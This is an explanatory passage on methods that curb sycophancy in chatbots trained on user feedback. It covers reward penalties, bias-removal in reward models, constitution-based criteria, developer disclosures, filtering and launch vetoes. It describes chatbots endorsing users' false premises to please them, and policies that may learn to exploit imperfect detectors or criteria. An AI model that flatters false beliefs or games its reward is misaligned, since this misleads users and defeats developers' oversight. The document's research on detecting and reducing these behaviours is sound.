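More ratings or better-chosen raters won't help if people prefer to hear that they are right. Shapira and colleagues propose changing the reward. They require that the new policy endorse users' false beliefs no more often than the starting policy did. Among the policies that meet this constraint, they look for the one closest to what ordinary training would have produced.

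They prove that there is exactly one such policy, and that a developer can reach it by subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of every answer that endorses a false belief:

λ = max(0, (1/t) × log(m₁/m₀)).

As before, t is the tilt strength, and m₁ and m₀ are the average weights, e^(t × reward), of answers that endorse the belief and answers that correct it. In the black living room example, endorsements scored 1.0 and corrections 0.5. At a tilt of 2, m₁ is 7.39 and m₀ is 2.72, so λ = ½ × log(m₁/m₀) = ½ × log(2.72) = 0.5. This penalty exactly cancels the endorsements' 0.5 lead in reward, so the chatbot keeps endorsing the tenant's false premise 30% of the time. Ordinary training would have raised the rate to 54%.

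When scores vary within each group, the right penalty depends on how strongly the developer trains. In the earlier case where one correction in ten was exceptionally good, the formula gives a penalty of 0.40 at a tilt of 0.5. At a tilt of 2 it gives no penalty, because strong training already favours the exceptional corrections.

The method is attractive because it changes little else. The penalty lowers the reward for every endorsement by the same amount, so the policy still learns which corrections are clearer or kinder. But the constraint only stops the problem from growing. A chatbot that begins by agreeing with 30% of false premises will still do so, unless the developer chooses a larger penalty than the formula gives. Calculating λ for every prompt would also be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues derive a single penalty for all prompts that contain a false belief. This keeps the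 average rate of endorsement from rising, though the rate may still rise on some prompts.

Detecting the behaviour is the hard part, because a person or program must recognise that the user's belief is false and that the answer endorses it. For the black paint, that takes knowledge of tenancy law. A developer with a reliable detector of legal errors could use it to reward correct answers directly. Shapira and colleagues warn that endorsement is often implicit, for example when an answer mentions only the facts on the user's side, and that a policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit its mistakes. They did not test the penalty, but they credit Papadatos and Freedman (2024) with showing that a similar one reduces sycophancy when a reward model picks the best of several drafts.

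### Removing sycophancy from a reward model

A simpler idea is to penalise all agreement, even when the user is right. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) show why this is unlikely to work well in *One Bias After Another*. They took questions that each of five public reward models could answer correctly by itself, then added the user's suggestion to the prompt and tested the models again. The first column of figures below should be 0% and the second 100%.

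| Reward model | Sided with a wrong suggestion | Sided with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |

The researchers then tried to remove the bias from inside the models. For a given trait, they averaged a reward model's internal activations over examples with the trait and over examples without it. The difference between the averages gives a direction p, scaled to length one. They subtracted the part of each activation h that lies along it:

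new h = h − (p · h) × p.

The subtraction worked for simple traits. The reward models had scored correct answers too low when they expressed uncertainty, and the subtraction reduced that penalty in all five models. It failed for sycophancy because it couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing some other loss. The models' signal for agreeing with the user seems to overlap with signals that help identify good answers.

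The study also found that an earlier correction had gone too far. Developers had trained the newer reward models not to favour long answers, and some now preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Anyone who removes a bias should therefore test for the opposite one.

In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) found a way to penalise sycophancy without knowing whether the user is right. They turned Anthropic's published constitution for Claude into 329 criteria and used 89 of them in their experiments. Language models scored answers on each criterion, and the reward was a weighted sum of the scores. To score sycophancy, the grader removed the user's opinion from the prompt and compared the original answer with new answers. A change in the verdict showed that the opinion had influenced it.

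The researchers first derived the weights from AI models' rankings of answers under the constitution. Although the constitution discourages sycophancy, the rankings from Gemma 3 12B gave it a positive weight. The weight was near zero for Qwen3 14B and negative for GPT-OSS 20B. The researchers could see this incentive directly and reverse it, whereas in an ordinary reward model it would have been hidden among billions of parameters. They replaced the weight with increasingly strong penalties, chose the highest-scoring answers under each penalty, and trained the models to imitate those answers.

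In the test, each model rated the same piece of writing after the user had said they liked it or disliked it. Stronger penalties substantially narrowed the gap between the two ratings in all three models, including on arguments, which the training had left out. Some gap remained, partly because the grader sometimes misjudged which answer was more sycophantic.

This is probably the most promising of these methods for user feedback, since a developer could fit the same criteria to thumbs ratings and see what users reward. These experiments used AI judgements rather than user ratings. Gaebler and colleagues also trained on a fixed pool of answers and leave open whether a policy would learn to exploit the criteria in full reinforcement learning. The test for sycophancy checks consistency, not accuracy, so a chatbot that tells every tenant thirty days, whatever they believe, would pass even if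 that answer were wrong.

A second experiment suggests that weighted criteria can also filter out bias. The researchers planted a gender bias in the preference labels for job recommendations. Ordinary reward models passed the bias on to the chatbots, while the weighted criteria let little of it through, because no criterion recorded which gender an answer favoured. By the same logic, a reward with no criterion for farewells would be less likely to pick up users' habit of giving them hearts, unless another criterion, such as warmth, acted as a proxy.

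Other researchers have modified the reward model's training. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) varied how closely agreeing with the user correlated with being correct in the data. An ordinary reward model's worst-case accuracy was 47%, about the same as random scoring (49%), and the paper's method did better. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports that its method also resists flattering but wrong answers. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) splits the reward so that training can discourage giving in to user pressure separately from ignoring the evidence the model was given. It describes itself as a controlled case study and doesn't claim to eliminate sycophancy in general.

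### What developers disclose

Companies have published much less about their corrections than academics have. The table covers the products whose use of feedback came up earlier.

| Developer and product | Signal | Use | Published weight | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Meta AI | Hearts | Reward in a live experiment | 0.1 or 0.3, beside 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety | Separate safety reward |
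| Meta, AI characters | Thumbs-up, continued chat | Extra score for choosing training examples | None | Main reward from annotators, style monitoring, safety tests before release |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down | Reward in the April 2025 update, A/B tests | None | Sycophancy tests, power to block a launch |
| Cursor, Composer | Kept edits, dissatisfied follow-ups | Reward | None | Test suite before each release, monitoring for reward hacking |
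| Cursor, Tab | Accepted and rejected suggestions | Reward | Illustrative values only (0.75 and −0.25) | Penalty for rejected suggestions |
| Anthropic, Claude | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down | Policy permits training | None in the policy | None in the policy |
| Google, Gemini | Submitted feedback | Policy permits use in developing AI | None in the policy | Staff review, under the policy |

The last two rows are based on data-use policies, which wouldn't normally include reward weights. OpenAI says that in choosing rewards it considers, among other things, correctness, helpfulness, safety, adherence to its Model Spec and whether users like the answers. It says the relative weights shape the model's behaviour, but does not disclose them.

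Even a published weight is hard to interpret. Suppose a company gives user feedback a weight of 0.1, and responses that endorse a false premise score 2 points higher on the feedback reward than responses that correct it, but the same on everything else. At a tilt strength of 10, training multiplies the odds of endorsement by e^(0.1 × 2 × 10), or 7.4, which raises the endorsement rate from 30% to 76%. To judge whether a weight is small, an outsider would also need to know how widely the scores vary and how hard the company trains. Meta's experiment with hearts is more informative because Meta reported how the chatbot changed at each weight.

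### Feedback as a filter

Meta's team for AI characters reduced the role of user feedback the most. Nie and colleagues trained classifiers to predict five signals: a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down, a heart, a written comment, and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes. They found the data noisy even after heavy filtering and eventually used only the thumbs-up and continuation classifiers. These two only help the main reward model, which was trained on annotators' feedback, rank the drafts that the chatbot learns to imitate.

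Filtering examples by feedback shifts a model's behaviour less than using the feedback as a reward, at least at first. If the developer picks the best of four drafts, a behaviour can be at most about four times as common in the chosen examples as in the drafts, so a habit that appears in 0.1% of drafts can reach at most 0.4%. Reinforcement learning has no such fixed limit, and at a tilt of 10, a reward lead of half a point would take the same habit from 0.1% to 13%. But Meta rebuilds its set of examples for each new version of the chatbot, so the effect of filtering could accumulate. If every round favoured the habit as strongly as possible, it could reach 23% after four rounds. Filtering also does little to restrain behaviour that is already common, as the earlier example of selecting endorsements from four drafts showed.

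Nie and colleagues had sound reasons for using user signals as a filter rather than as a reward, and they say the filter keeps the policy from over-optimising. The evidence that it does is weaker, because they didn't publish an A/B test comparing the two approaches.

### Watching for style, and blocking a launch

The same team monitors features such as length, lists, emojis and stock phrases. It compares how often each appears in preferred and rejected replies, in the drafts the filter accepts and discards, and in the chatbot's output after each stage of training. If emojis are much more common among preferred replies, the reward model may be learning to give higher scores to replies with emojis. Before training a reward model, the team also discards some pairs of replies that differ too much in length or number of emojis.

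Some of these measures clearly helped. A program that removed overused phrases such as "OMG" from training examples and prompts reduced repetitive phrases in live conversations by 60%. Monitoring did not stop version 12, which overused emojis, from reaching users, but it helped the team diagnose the fault and correct it in later versions. Monitoring also works only for features that somebody has thought to list, and a factual error such as a wrong deadline has no particular style to monitor.

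The last safeguard is to refuse to release a bad model. Meta deploys a new version of its characters only after automated safety tests and red-teaming, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour. OpenAI now lets behaviour problems block a launch even when users like the model. Such a veto is valuable, but it can't make up for a training reward that favours bad behaviour. Suppose a test catches 90% of sycophantic models and never rejects a sound one. If 10% of a company's candidate models are sycophantic, only about 1% of those that pass will be. If the training reward makes 90% of the candidates sycophantic, about 47% of those that pass will be sycophantic.
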